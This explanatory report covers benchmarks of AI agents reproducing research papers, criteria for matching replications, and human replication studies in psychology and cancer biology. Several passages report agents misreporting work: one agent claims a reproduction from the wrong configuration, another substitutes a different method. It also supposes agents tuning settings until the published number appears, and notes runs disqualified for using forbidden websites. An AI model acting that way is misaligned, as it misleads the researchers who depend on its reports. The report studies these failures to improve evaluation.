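Salunkhe and colleagues did not test Claude, GPT or Gemini because of the cost. RECLAIM's rates come from three open-weight models and one from Meta, and the best current agents would probably score higher.

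### What happens when the mix of papers changes

RECLAIM's overall score depends on its tiers being equal in size. Salunkhe and colleagues made them equal to measure each tier's rate with similar precision, but NeurIPS papers aren't evenly split across the tiers. Of the 687 that the language model fully checked, 33% belong in the Run tier, 44% in Retrain and 13% in Reimplement. The other 10% had no experiments or were missing essential artifacts.

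To estimate how DeepSeek-V4-Flash would do on the conference's own mix, multiply its success rate in each tier by that tier's share, add the results, and divide by the total share of the three tiers:

(0.33 × 14/34 + 0.44 × 9/33 + 0.13 × 4/33) / (0.33 + 0.44 + 0.13) = 0.272 / 0.90 ≈ 0.30

The estimate is about 30%, compared with 27% in the benchmark. The calculation divides by 0.90 because the three shares add up to 90%. Without the division, the result would be 27%, which happens to match the benchmark score and would wrongly suggest that the mix made no difference. That 27% estimates the share of all 687 papers the agent would reproduce if the untestable ones counted as misses.

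The correction is small because most of the weight taken from the Reimplement tier goes to the Retrain tier, where the agent did only moderately better. With about 33 papers in each tier, chance alone could move the 30% figure by roughly ten points in either direction, which is more than the correction does.

Restricting the test to one type of paper would change the score much more. With the same agent, conference and judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would score 41% if RECLAIM contained only Run papers, as CORE-Bench in effect does, and 12% if it contained only Reimplement papers. On Reimplement papers alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would fall behind Muse Spark 1.2 by one paper.

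Even after correcting for the tiers, the 100 papers are not a random sample of the conference. The researchers also spread their 200-paper pool across groups that needed different amounts of compute, which gave it a median of 14.8 H100-hours, against 3.95 for all eligible papers. Within most groups, they then took the experiments that needed the least compute. Since agents do worse on experiments that need more compute, a full estimate would have to adjust for this too, and make some assumption about the 313 papers that the language model could not fully check.

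### Fields outside machine learning

PaperBenchX tasks are often difficult because they require specialist software. An agent may have to simulate an antenna or calculate the electronic structure of a material. A simulation can run without errors but still describe the wrong physical system. Wu and colleagues had an expert choose each paper and claim, build a private workflow for the experiment and run it. The expert then ran it again from a clean start, and two other experts reviewed the task. The process took more than 1,000 hours, or about ten per task.

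Agents receive the paper, a description of the task and the installed software. They submit a workflow, which the organisers rerun from scratch before grading the output. A task counts as fully reproduced if the agent earns more than 90% of the rubric credit.

GPT-6 Astra did best of the ten agents, averaging 59.08% of the credit and fully reproducing 13 of the 93 tasks. There were 71 tasks that no agent fully reproduced. Irreproducible papers are unlikely to explain most of those failures, because an expert's workflow had run successfully for every task. The strict threshold may explain some of them, since an agent can lose credit for a wrong result or for missing evidence, such as a record that a calculation had settled on a stable answer.

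The research area affected the average score more than the model did. The ten agents' averages across all areas ranged from 28% to 59%, while the 12 areas' averages across all agents ranged from 34% for radio-frequency filters and related surfaces to 84% for computational materials science. Each area has only about eight tasks, so a few unusual papers could shift its average. Even so, a test drawn only from materials science would make the same agents look far more capable. By contrast, none of the agents tested on PRBench, a 2026 test that uses physics papers, reproduced a paper from start to finish, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*.

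RECLAIM left out the most expensive models, and PaperBenchX's results suggest that stronger models would raise its rates. On PaperBenchX, GPT-6 Astra fully reproduced 13 tasks, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a later version of RECLAIM's strongest agent, fully reproduced 7. The gap could be larger or smaller on machine learning papers.

### What filtering gains and loses

CORE-Bench and PaperBenchX both include a paper only after someone has made its experiment work. This brings the base rate b close to 1 in the formula from the first section, score = b × p + (1 − b) × q. The score then measures p, the agent's success rate on reproducible claims. The highest possible score is close to 100%, and failures are usually due to the agent or the grading.

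The highest score an agent could achieve on RECLAIM is unknown, because Salunkhe and colleagues confirmed that the artifacts were accessible, but not that they yielded the published number. The human studies of machine learning papers with code and data are too small, and their success rates vary too much, to provide an estimate.

Filtering prevents the test from measuring q, the agent's rate of suspect matches. A careful agent and a careless one might each reproduce 90% of the sound claims they attempt. When a claim is unsound, the careful agent reports that it could not get the result, while the careless one keeps changing settings until the published number appears, and succeeds half the time. Both would score 90% on a filtered test.

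An unfiltered test can be worse. Suppose 74% of its claims are sound, roughly the share of papers that SCORE's analysts could reproduce using the same data, and the judge accepts any result that matches the paper's. The careful agent then scores 67% and the careless one 80%. Adding bad papers therefore helps only if the organisers know which ones are bad and grade them differently.

For a small experiment, Nadgir and colleagues chose ten award-winning machine learning papers and ten social science papers without requiring that anyone had reproduced them. The social science papers included two that the Institute for Replication had not been able to reproduce perfectly. All the papers still had to have public code and data and need less than 45 minutes of computing. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce them, sometimes alone and sometimes with an agent running GPT-5.4.

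For eight of the ten machine learning papers, at least one attempt matched the chosen result. Attempts on one of the other two gave a different number, and attempts on the other gave no result. Each paper had only two or three attempts, too few to tell whether those two are irreproducible. But both are prize-winning papers with public code, and the selectors expected them to run. A less carefully chosen set would probably include more such papers, and a filtered benchmark would leave them out.

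### New papers, old papers and what models remember

A model may have seen a paper's code during training and can then succeed partly by remembering it, a problem called contamination. All the agents in RECLAIM came out after the papers they worked on. Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge that a remembered fix would count as a reproduction and could inflate the rates in the tiers with released code. The machines they used rarely matched the original ones, so memory alone would often not have been enough. The risk is lower in the Reimplement tier, where there was no released code to remember, and this may be another reason agents did worse there.

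Almost all of PaperBench's 20 papers have public code. This code was probably published too late to be in the training data of early 2025 models, but Starace and colleagues warned that later models might be trained on it, so newer scores may be inflated. An agent with internet access can also look up the code during the test. PaperBench's organisers searched the logs for forbidden websites and disqualified 10 of 646 runs for using them.

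Organisers can reduce contamination by hiding tasks or replacing them. Wu and colleagues have published 12 of their 93 tasks and keep the rest private. This protects the rubrics and the experts' workflows, but the papers are public and models can still learn from them. Salunkhe and colleagues designed RECLAIM so that others can rebuild it every year from new conference papers. A language model does most of the work of sorting the papers, and people audit only the pool from which the final papers come. New papers also make it harder for developers to tune a scaffold to one fixed set of tasks, since Nadgir and colleagues identify such tuning as another way to inflate scores.

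Replacing the papers every year, however, makes scores harder to compare over time. Hughes tested agents on Replica, which gives them one hour and one graphics chip to reproduce a paper's experiments, often at a reduced scale. Every agent did worse on more recent papers. Hughes suggests that training data contain less about recent papers, and that recent experiments need more computing power and are harder to scale down sensibly. The first explanation would mean that scores on older papers overstate agents' ability. Either could explain a drop in scores when RECLAIM changes its papers. Before concluding anything about progress, organisers would need to run some of the same agents on the old and new papers, and compare papers that need similar computing power.

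Another drawback of new papers is that hardly anyone has tried to reproduce them. The large human projects cover older papers, and a current model may have read those papers, their code and the published findings on which ones failed. Evaluators therefore have to choose between old papers that people have already tried to reproduce and new papers that the model is less likely to have seen.

PaperBenchX offers a solution that takes about ten expert hours per task. Its experts privately record which experiments work, and they could do the same for new papers. They will also find experiments they cannot get to work. Test builders normally repair or discard these, but they could give them to a second expert instead. If both experts failed for the same reason, the paper could stay in the test as a known bad case that no model has read about.

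## What counts as a match with the published result?

SCORE's replications succeeded 28.6% of the time by one criterion and 74.8% by another. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* applied thirteen yes-or-no criteria to the same set of studies, and its headline rate of about half comes from one of them. Some criteria did not suit every study, but the lowest rate still comes from 157 of the 164 papers and the highest from 153, so differences in coverage explain little of the spread.

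*A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (Heyard, Pawel and colleagues, 2025) found 50 measures in 49 large projects and 97 methods papers, and concluded that each is used to answer a different question. Two results can agree to the last digit, point in the same direction, or merely support the same conclusion. Anyone who grades an AI agent has to decide which kind of agreement to require.

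### One pair of studies under thirteen criteria

Suppose an original study finds a correlation of r = 0.25 among 150 people, and a replication finds r = 0.10 among 400. The correlations are SCORE's medians and the sample sizes are invented. Statisticians first convert each correlation to Fisher's z scale, where the sampling error depends only on the sample size n:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

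The original becomes 0.255 with a standard error of 0.082, and the replication 0.100 with a standard error of 0.050.

The most common criterion requires the replication to have the same sign as the original and to be statistically significant, meaning at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The replication here is 0.100 / 0.050, or about 2.0, standard errors from zero, so it just passes.

Another criterion requires the original estimate to lie inside the replication's 95% confidence interval:

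0.100 ± 1.96/√397 = 0.002 to 0.199

The original 0.255 lies outside, so the replication fails. This criterion treats the original estimate as if it had no error of its own. A prediction interval allows for the error in both studies:

0.255 ± 1.96 × √(1/147 + 1/397) = 0.066 to 0.445

The replication's 0.100 lies inside, so it passes.

Failing to find a significant difference between two effects is weaker evidence of a match than showing that they are close. Two effects pass an equivalence test only if the data rule out any difference larger than a preset threshold. Van Aert and colleagues use 0.2. The estimates here differ by 0.155, and adding 1.645 standard errors of that difference (0.159) gives 0.314, which exceeds 0.2, so the pair fails the test. But the estimates don't differ significantly either, so SCORE's "correspondence test", which combines both tests, would classify the pair as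 indeterminate and leave it out of the count.

The "small telescopes" criterion starts from the effect that the original study would have had a 33% chance of detecting. For an original study with 150 people, that is about 0.125. The replication fails only if its effect is significantly smaller than this. An effect of 0.100 passes because it is only half a standard error smaller.

A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. SCORE required the replication data to favour an effect over no effect by a factor of more than 10. A result 2.0 standard errors from zero cannot produce a factor above about 7.4 (e raised to 2.0²/2), whatever effect sizes the hypothesis allows, so the replication fails this test. The replication Bayes factor compares no effect with the effect that the original study estimated. Here it is about 1.06, which passes SCORE's threshold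 of 1 for this measure but not the threshold of 3 in van Aert and colleagues' main analysis.

Finally, a meta-analysis pools the two studies, weighting each by n − 3. The pooled estimate is 0.142, or 3.3 standard errors from zero, so the pair passes easily. The original result was already significant, which makes the pooled estimate more likely to be significant too.

| Criterion | What success requires | SCORE's success rate | The example |
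|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | The pooled effect is significant in the original direction | 75% | Pass |
| Small telescopes | The new effect is not significantly smaller than one the original had a 33% chance of detecting | 69% | Pass |
| Bayesian meta-analysis | The pooled data favour an effect by a factor above 3 | 59% | Pass |
| Prediction interval | The new estimate lies in a range that allows for error in both studies | 51% | Pass |
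| Subjective interpretation | The replication team or a coordinator considers it a success | 51% | Depends on the person |
| Replication Bayes factor | The new data favour the original's estimate over no effect | 50% | Pass |
| Sign and significance | The new effect is significant in the original direction | 49% | Pass |
| Sceptical p-value | The new data conflict with the view of someone just sceptical enough to dismiss the original | 49% | Narrow fail |
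| Correspondence test | The data rule out a large difference between the effects | 45% | Indeterminate |
| Sum of p-values | The two one-sided p-values add up to less than 0.035 | 42% | Pass |
| Original's confidence interval | The new estimate lies inside it | 39% | Pass |
| Bayes factor | The new data favour an effect by a factor above 10 | 35% | Fail |
| Replication's confidence interval | The original estimate lies inside it | 29% | Fail |

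The example passes eight criteria and fails three, even though neither research team made a mistake. Across SCORE's papers, the median correlation between pairs of criteria was 0.51, so two criteria often gave different results.

No criterion is best for every purpose. A replication also fails the three criteria that use confidence or prediction intervals if its effect is much larger than the original. That makes sense if the exact size matters, but much less if the claim is only that an effect exists. Pooling the original and replication results is reasonable if nobody selected the original for being positive, but SCORE selected only positive claims. The analysts' subjective verdicts didn't offer an independent check because they correlated at 0.98 with statistical significance, although other raters might have used a different standard.

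### Why two studies often cannot settle the question

To find out how often these verdicts are wrong, van Aert and colleagues numerically constructed cases with known true correlations of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. They used sample sizes typical of SCORE, with 97, 218 or 2,236 participants in the original studies and 215, 556 or 2,231 in the replications, and added a very large replication sample of 10,000. For each combination, they computed 100 equally likely results for the original and 100 for the replication, then applied the criteria to all 10,000 pairs. They made every original result significant because 96% of the original results in the SCORE data they used were.

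The sign-and-significance criterion rarely passed an effect that did not exist, with a false success rate below 5%. Its weakness was that it missed small, real effects. When the true correlation was 0.1, it performed well only if the replication had at least 2,231 participants. The formula above implies that a replication with 556 participants, the median in these data, would find a significant effect about two thirds of the time, and one with 215 would find it less than a third of the time.

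Van Aert and colleagues advise against using the replication's confidence interval. A large replication has a narrow interval, which can easily exclude the noisy estimate from a small original study. With the sample sizes in the example, about 31% of pairs would fail this test even if both studies measured exactly the same effect and nobody had selected the original for being significant.

The prediction interval errs in the other direction. When the original had only 97 participants, the interval counted up to about 40% of pairs with different true effects as matches, even with 10,000 people in the replication, because a larger replication cannot remove the uncertainty in the original. The equivalence test could not succeed with samples of 97 and 215. At those sizes, 1.645 standard errors of the difference come to 0.204, which exceeds the threshold of 0.2 even before adding any observed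 difference.

Pooling the original study with its replication also carries over the original's bias. For an original and a replication with 218 and 556 participants and no true effect, ordinary meta-analysis gave an average correlation of 0.044, because the comparison included only originals with inflated results. By a rough calculation, about a fifth of such pairs would pass SCORE's meta-analysis criterion.

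Because a single pair of studies contains so little information, van Aert and colleagues recommend only the equivalence test, and only when both samples are large. For SCORE's data, they preferred to estimate the combined effect with methods that correct for the selection of original studies with significant results. The share of pairs in which they could reject "no effect" still ranged from 59.2% to 81.3%, depending on the method.

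An agent that tests a claim on new data can choose a suitable dataset, run the right analysis and still meet or miss the criterion for a match by chance. A grader can judge whether the analysis was sound and whether the reported estimate and its uncertainty are correct, but whether a single result matched is weak evidence about the agent.

### When the target is one number

In machine learning, the target is usually one number, such as SharpZO's accuracy of 79.42%. Repeated runs give different numbers because training starts from random values and because hardware and software affect the arithmetic. This variation is analogous to sampling error, but many papers do not report it.

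In RECLAIM, the target that Salunkhe and colleagues fix in advance also includes the exact setup, which for SharpZO is the CLIP ViT-B/16 model with sixteen labelled examples per class. The setup must be able to produce the published value. For example, a target shouldn't pair the settings for one dataset with an average over nineteen. Fixing the criterion in advance also prevents a grader from choosing a convenient rule after seeing the result.

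Of RECLAIM's 100 targets, 62 are values the agent has to come close to. Another 21 require it to beat a baseline, meaning the method the paper compares its own with, and 14 require it to clear a threshold. For a value, the tolerance is the margin the authors state, or 5% of the published number if they state none. Under the 5% rule, any accuracy from 75.4% to 83.4% would match SharpZO's, so a run with 78.9% accuracy would pass.

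A stricter tolerance would fail many faithful runs. Suppose an evaluator allows only 1 percentage point, and the accuracy of single runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Let the published number be an average of m runs and the agent's an average of k runs. The standard deviation of the difference between them is

1.5 × √(1/m + 1/k)

If the published result and the reproduced result each come from a single run, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 2.12 points. A tolerance of 1 point is then only 0.47 standard deviations, so about 64% of faithful reruns would miss it.

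Even if the agent averages five runs, 54% of faithful attempts still miss when the published number comes from a single run. That falls to 29% when the published number is also an average of five runs. If the published number is the best of five runs, it is typically about 1.7 points above the method's average, so a faithful attempt will usually fall short.

The tolerance would have to be about 4.2 points to pass 95% of faithful single runs. The 5% rule gives 4.0 points for SharpZO, so it would work well if the standard deviation really were 1.5. For other papers, the rule is far too loose. TAMI is a method for predicting links in networks that change over time, with a published average precision of 98.89. When an agent in RECLAIM trained it with five random seeds, the results ranged from 98.88 to 98.92, with a standard deviation of 0.016. A tolerance of 0.05 points would have been enough,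 but the 5% rule allows 4.9, about a hundred times as much.

The width of a relative tolerance also depends on how the authors express the result. An accuracy of 97.3% is the same result as an error rate of 2.7%. A 5% tolerance on the accuracy is about 4.9 points, so an accuracy of 92.5% would match. A 5% tolerance on the error rate is 0.135 points, so the accuracy would have to be between about 97.2% and 97.4%.

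A tolerance can be larger than the improvement a paper reports. LayerNorm Scaling changes the design of language models to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Its paper reports a perplexity of 25.76 with the change and 26.73 without it. A 5% tolerance around 25.76 extends to 27.05, so a model without the change would also count as a match.

In RECLAIM, DeepSeek-V4-Flash trained both versions for this paper and got 24.93 with the change and 25.07 without, an improvement of 0.14 compared with the published 0.97. The run still scored 8 out of 10 and counted as reproduced. The judge noted the smaller improvement as a deviation that the agent had disclosed. A single run of each version cannot establish whether the improvement is really smaller, but the paper's central claim was about the improvement, and a result close to 25.76 does not test that claim.

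The choice of tolerance could change RECLAIM's overall results substantially. A tolerance wide enough to accept the 76 faithful runs that fell outside the one used would have raised the share of attempts counted as reproduced from 18% to 37%. Some of those runs missed by more than any sensible tolerance would allow, so the rate under a well-chosen tolerance would be below 37%.

### Number, direction or conclusion

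Requiring the exact number makes sense when nothing in the procedure is random. An analyst who reruns a regression on the same data with the same code should get the same coefficients, and any difference means something has changed. For a newly trained neural network, an exact match could be a coincidence, but it would be a reason to check whether the agent copied the number.

Grading by direction comes closer to what many machine learning papers claim, that one method beats another. RECLAIM grades such targets by strict inequality, so the claim passes if the method scores 41% and the baseline 40%. But chance can easily decide the result. With the same standard deviation of 1.5 points and one run of each method, a new method that is no better than the baseline would score higher half the time. One that is truly better by 1 point would score higher only 68% of the time. Graders who use direction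 should therefore require several runs of both methods and a margin larger than chance would readily produce.

A result that beats the published number can still come from the wrong experiment. In one RECLAIM task, the target was a method for finding short routes between 5,000 points. The paper reports routes 3.25% longer than the best possible with an optional setting switched off. A bug kept that setting on, and Qwen3.6-27B measured 2.86%, which it reported as a successful reproduction. The paper lists the same 2.86% in a separate row, for the version with the setting on. RECLAIM's judge gave the attempt a 6. A grader who accepted any result at least as good as the target would have passed it.

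In another task, Muse Spark 1.2 had to reproduce an accuracy of 79.01% using an unusual training rule. The rule worked badly in the agent's tests, so the agent replaced it with a standard one and reached 89.26%. The judge disqualified the run because the agent had measured a different method.

Grading by conclusion allows for legitimate differences in numbers and setup, but it requires the most judgement. One accuracy figure on one dataset, for example, supports only part of SharpZO's general conclusion about its method. A grader could also require the agent to run the rival methods itself and find the same ordering on several datasets. That would test the conclusion better, but it takes more computing time and requires more decisions about how to handle mixed results.

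A grader can best judge a comparative claim by checking both the number and the direction. Closeness to the published value is evidence that the agent ran the right experiment, and running both methods under the same conditions tests whether the reported advantage appears. Recording the two results separately lets the grader distinguish an agent that matched the number but did not find the advantage from one that found the advantage but with different overall values.

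### Full and partial credit

RECLAIM also gives credit to attempts that score below the 8 out of 10 needed to count as reproduced. A result just outside the tolerance, obtained with the authors' code, can get a 7. A clear miss from a properly run experiment gets a 6, and an untested reimplementation whose result is far off gets a 4. An agent that was running the right experiment but ran out of time or memory before producing a number gets a 3.

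Partial credit reveals differences between models that a pass rate hides. Of the 33 Retrain papers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fully reproduced 9 and MiniMax-M2.7 fully reproduced 5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 6 or more on 22 papers, while MiniMax-M2.7 did so on 9. MiniMax-M2.7 failed to get a properly measured result on most of the 33 papers, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash usually got one but missed the target.

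The two measures can also rank agents differently. On the Run papers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 14 of 34 and Muse Spark 1.2 reproduced 9, but Muse Spark 1.2 had the higher average score, 5.47 to 5.29. Each agent had only one attempt per paper, so neither comparison shows conclusively which is better. Someone who wants a finished reproduction would still choose by the number of papers reproduced, while someone who plans to complete the work by hand might choose by average score.

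An average score is hard to interpret on its own. An agent that gets a 6 on each of ten papers reproduces none of them, but it has the same average as an agent that gets six 10s and four 0s and so reproduces six. On PaperBenchX, GPT-6 Astra earned 59% of the credit but fully reproduced 14% of the tasks. The steps on the scale are also a matter of convention, since nobody has shown that moving from 3 to 4 is as large an improvement as moving from 7 to 8. Evaluators who use partial credit should also report the share of full matches, and preferably how many attempts received each score.

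### Counting claims or papers

A project's results can depend on whether it counts verdicts by claim or by paper. SCORE's rate was higher by claim than by paper. Other results also differed. For example, the replication effect was smaller than the original in 80.3% of papers but in 70.3% of claims.

Whether to count papers or individual claims depends on how closely the claims in a paper are linked. If they always succeed or fail together, each paper should count once, because ten claims give no more information than one. If they are independent, each claim should count separately.

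An AI agent's results on claims from the same paper are often strongly linked. If the agent cannot install the software for a paper, it fails every claim that depends on that software. An agent that reproduces all nine claims in one paper and fails the only claim in another has a success rate of 90% by claim and 50% by paper.

A third option is to count a paper as reproduced only if every claim matches. Papers with many claims are then less likely to pass. If an agent has an independent 80% chance on each claim, it will match all five claims in a paper only 33% of the time.

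The unit also affects how precise a score is. Suppose a test has 100 claims, five from each of 20 papers, and an agent succeeds on half. The standard error of its score is 5 percentage points if the claims are independent, but 11 points if the claims within each paper always succeed or fail together, because the test then has in effect only 20 observations. PaperBench's 8,316 requirements also come from only 20 papers, so they give a detailed picture of each attempt but much weaker evidence of how an agent would do on other papers.

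## When a human replication failed, how did researchers find out why?

A replication can fail because the original finding was false or because the real effect is much smaller than the published one. The replicators may have made a mistake or missed a step that the paper does not describe. The effect may appear only among certain people or at a certain time. A good replication of a true finding can also fail by chance. If two identical studies each have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, one will detect it and the other will miss it 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

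A single failed attempt rarely shows which of these happened. Researchers learned most when they ran the same study many times and changed one thing, such as the protocol, the place or the analyst. One of the most informative tests followed a dispute over the 2015 psychology project.

### The dispute over the psychology project

In *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*, Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016) argued that psychology could be highly reproducible despite the project's low success rate. They blamed the failures on chance and on replications that didn't follow the original studies closely enough.

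The project had compared its failure rate with the rate expected from sampling error alone, about 8 failures in 100 if every original finding is true. But many replications also changed the procedure or the population, which adds variation. To estimate how much, Gilbert and colleagues used the first Many Labs study, in which 36 laboratories repeated the same experiments. They treated each laboratory's result in turn as the original and checked how often the other laboratories' results fell inside its 95% confidence interval. Only 65.5% did, so by that standard about 34 of 100 replications would fail even if every original finding were true.

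Members of the project replied. Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016), in *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*, pointed out an error in how their critics described the role of chance. Gilbert and colleagues had assumed that chance puts only 5% of replications outside the original's interval, but the replication has sampling error too. If both studies have the same number of participants, the share that falls inside is

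P(|Z| < 1.96/√2) ≈ 83%

where Z follows the standard normal distribution. For the project's own samples and its own version of the measure, Anderson and colleagues put the expected rate at 78.5%. The actual rate was 47.4%.

Gilbert, King and colleagues answered in *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment* that this correction helps their case because it means chance causes more failures. That is true, but even their own figure of 65.5% is 18 points above 47.4%.

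Researchers can learn more from the direction of the misses than from their number. When Many Labs laboratories disagreed, the second result was larger about half the time, but in the psychology project, 83% of the replications found a smaller effect than the original. Sampling error in the replications would not produce such a lopsided pattern, so either the published effects were inflated or something about the replications had weakened the effects.

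Lakens (2016) criticised both sides for relying on confidence intervals, and concluded that nobody can know how many replications failed by chance. That number depends on the true size of each effect, which the replications were supposed to measure.

The argument about unfaithful replications was harder to settle. Gilbert and colleagues gave several examples, including a study in which Israelis had imagined the consequences of military service, while Americans in the replication imagined the consequences of a honeymoon. Before collecting data, the replication teams had asked the original authors about each protocol, and the project recorded 69% of the protocols as endorsed. Gilbert and colleagues pointed out that replications with endorsed protocols succeeded 59.7% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the others.

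Anderson and colleagues offered another explanation for that gap. Authors who doubted their own findings may have been less willing to endorse an attempt to repeat them. In the unendorsed group, only 11 authors had raised concerns, while 18 had never responded. The critics had listed six replications as unfaithful, but the original authors had recommended or accepted the change in three of them, and a fourth had succeeded. The replicators' own ratings of how closely they had followed the original were almost unrelated to success (r = 0.015).

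Gilbert and colleagues did not trust the replication teams' ratings of how closely their studies matched the originals. One team showed students in Amsterdam a video of Stanford students discussing Stanford's admissions policy in English, and rated this "virtually identical" to the original study at Stanford. It then tried an edited video at a college in Massachusetts and came close to the original result, but the project counted only the Amsterdam attempt.

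The endorsement figures fit both explanations. Bad protocols would lower the success rate, but so would weak findings whose authors were reluctant to endorse a replication. Anderson and colleagues therefore proposed an experiment in which researchers would revise the disputed protocols until experts approved them, then run the studies again.

### Rerunning the disputed studies

*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) ran that experiment on 10 of the 11 studies whose authors had raised concerns. Only one of the 10 had replicated in 2015. For each study, one protocol followed the disputed 2015 version. A second addressed the authors' concerns and went through formal peer review, often by the original researchers, until the journal accepted it.

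Several laboratories ran each study, with 13,955 participants at 59 sites in all. The original studies had a median of 76 participants, while the new ones had a median of about 1,280 across both protocols. For half of the studies, the laboratories could assign participants to the two protocols at random, so differences between laboratories could not explain any difference in results between the protocols.

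The median effect was r = 0.37 in the original studies, 0.04 in replications using the disputed protocols, and 0.05 in replications using the protocols revised after expert review. The estimated average gain from revision was 0.002 in one analysis (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.04) and 0.014 in another (−0.02 to 0.05). Expert review could therefore have closed only a small part of the gap between the original effects and the replications.

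Two of the ten revised protocols produced a significant effect in the original direction, and none of the disputed protocols did. If the published effects had been accurate, about nine in ten should have produced such an effect with either version.

Five of the ten studies were ones that Gilbert and colleagues had used as examples of unfaithful replication:

| Original study | What critics disliked about the 2015 version | Original r | Disputed protocol | Revised protocol |
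|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to reconcile after a conflict | A honeymoon replaced military service | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Americans' racial attitudes | The participants were Italian | 0.35 | 0.05 | −0.16 |
| Imagining a professor's question in class | Some participants had never been to college | 0.19 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Children finding targets on a screen | The children were older and the screen smaller | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
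| Reactions to an offensive remark | Dutch students watched Stanford students | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The reconciliation study is the strongest evidence for the critics. Its revised version replaced the honeymoon scenario with one in which a student's roommate asks them to move out, and the effect was significantly larger than with the disputed version. It was still two thirds smaller than the original effect, and one such improvement among ten studies could be luck. The study of racial attitudes counts against the critics. With American participants and English materials, the effect was in the wrong direction and differed significantly from the Italian result.

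The results on reactions to an offensive remark suggest a real but weaker effect. Neither protocol gave a significant result by itself, but the combined data support the original finding. The choice of protocol made almost no difference.

The small original samples help explain why the published effects were so large. With 76 participants, a correlation must reach about 0.23 to be significant. When Ebersole and colleagues pooled the original studies with all the replications, the median effect was 0.07. If a true effect is that small, any significant result from a study of 76 people will overstate it at least threefold. Most published results are significant. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* estimates that 89.6% of all claims in a sample of 200 papers were significant, including claims the project would not have selected for replication.

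Ebersole and colleagues also calculated the probability of a result at least as extreme as each original one if the original study and its replications had measured the same range of effects. The median probability was 4% for the revised protocols and 2% for the disputed ones. The calculation allows for variation between laboratories, so ordinary differences between sites cannot easily explain the large original effects.

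Many Labs 5 is strong evidence that the objections to the 2015 protocols do not explain most of these ten failures, but much weaker evidence about whether expert review improves replications in general. Some of the ten findings may be false, in which case a better protocol would not help. The disputed protocols were also carefully prepared, using original materials and an informal review. Expert advice might have improved a sloppy protocol much more.

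Experts also struggled to predict the results. Ebersole and colleagues had 31 researchers trade contracts that paid out if a replication succeeded. The traders read both protocols and a summary of the differences, and expected about three in ten replications to succeed under either protocol. Their prices barely correlated with which replications succeeded (r = 0.07), though 20 replications with so few successes are a weak test of forecasting.

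### Places, times and people

No replication repeats a study exactly, so replicators have to decide which differences matter. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* gives the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on whether the claim concerns Obama, sitting presidents or national leaders in general.

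If a finding holds only in certain places, a study run in many places should show a clear effect in some and none in others. Many Labs 2 could look for this pattern because it ran each of its 28 studies in at least 60 samples, with materials in 16 languages (Klein, 2018).

Klein and colleagues found significant variation between samples for 11 of the 28 effects, mostly the largest ones. Only one effect that was near zero overall varied significantly. The failed effects were therefore weak or absent nearly everywhere, rather than strong in some countries and missing in others. The order of the tasks and whether a study ran online or in a laboratory made very little difference. Results also differed little between samples from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies and samples from elsewhere. The size of a result depended more on the effect being studied than on the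 location of the study.

Many Labs 2 makes it less likely that a replication failed because of the choice of laboratory or country, but it cannot rule out causes that would affect every laboratory. All the laboratories used the same protocol for each study, so a flaw in the protocol would have weakened the effect everywhere. A change in society since the original study could have done the same.

Another common explanation for failure is that the replicators lacked skill. In *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect*, Protzko and Schooler (2020) examined 100 scientists who had tried to replicate one of five studies. They measured expertise by h-index, the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. The scientists' h-indexes and replication results both varied widely, but the two were unrelated.

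The h-index is a crude measure of skill, because a researcher can have many citations without much practice with a particular experiment. With a better measure, researchers might have found a link between skill and replication success. Skill clearly matters up to a point, since, as Ebersole and colleagues note, someone who cannot operate an eye tracker cannot replicate an eye-tracking study. The evidence suggests only that, among researchers who can already do the work, a more distinguished record does not make success more likely.

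### Information missing from the paper

In the psychology studies, replicators usually had enough information to run the experiment, and the argument was over whether they had run the right one. In cancer biology, many teams never got that far. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, recorded what stopped them at each stage:

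| Stage | Experiments remaining |
|---|---|
| Selected from 53 papers | 193 |
| Protocol accepted after peer review | 87 |
| Laboratory work started | 76 |
| Completed | 50 |

The replicators could not write a complete protocol for any of the 193 experiments from the published paper alone. For 17 experiments, they needed only a few clarifications, such as catalogue numbers or the density of cells at a certain step. For 39, they needed what they classed as strong or extreme clarification. In the worst cases, the paper did not include the number of cells to inject into each mouse or the day to take the measurements.

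The team also needed the original data to work out how large an effect to look for. At least some data were public for four experiments. Even after asking the authors, the team had no data for 68% of the experiments. When a paper contained only a graph, the team estimated averages and error bars from the height of the bars.

The original authors varied greatly in how much they helped. The team rated them very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but minimally helpful for 9% and not at all helpful for 32%, including those who never responded. Some authors tracked down former colleagues to answer questions, while others questioned the value of replication and declined to help. One author replied to a request for details that "a standard procedure was used." Authors who were asked more questions were only slightly less helpful (a correlation of −0.20), so the amount of work involved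 explains little of the variation.

Getting materials caused further delays. The team asked for cells, mice or other key materials for 136 experiments, and authors offered to share for 94 of them, but the materials did not always arrive. In one case the legal agreement for a piece of DNA was still unfinished after more than a year, so the team made the DNA itself.

Even complete, reviewed protocols often failed in the laboratory. Of the 76 experiments the teams started, 51 needed changes along the way, and the teams could make all the changes in only 21 of those. In one study, tumour cells were supposed to glow so researchers could follow the disease in living mice. The mice became ill, but the cells did not glow. The team selected brighter cells, ran a pilot study to find the right timing, and finished the experiment.

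Another team had to insert a gene into at least 80% of its cancer cells before starting the main test. It tried new cells, new DNA and the original authors' suggestions, but never reached 80% and eventually stopped, so it did not test the paper's claim that killing certain blood vessel cells shrinks the tumour.

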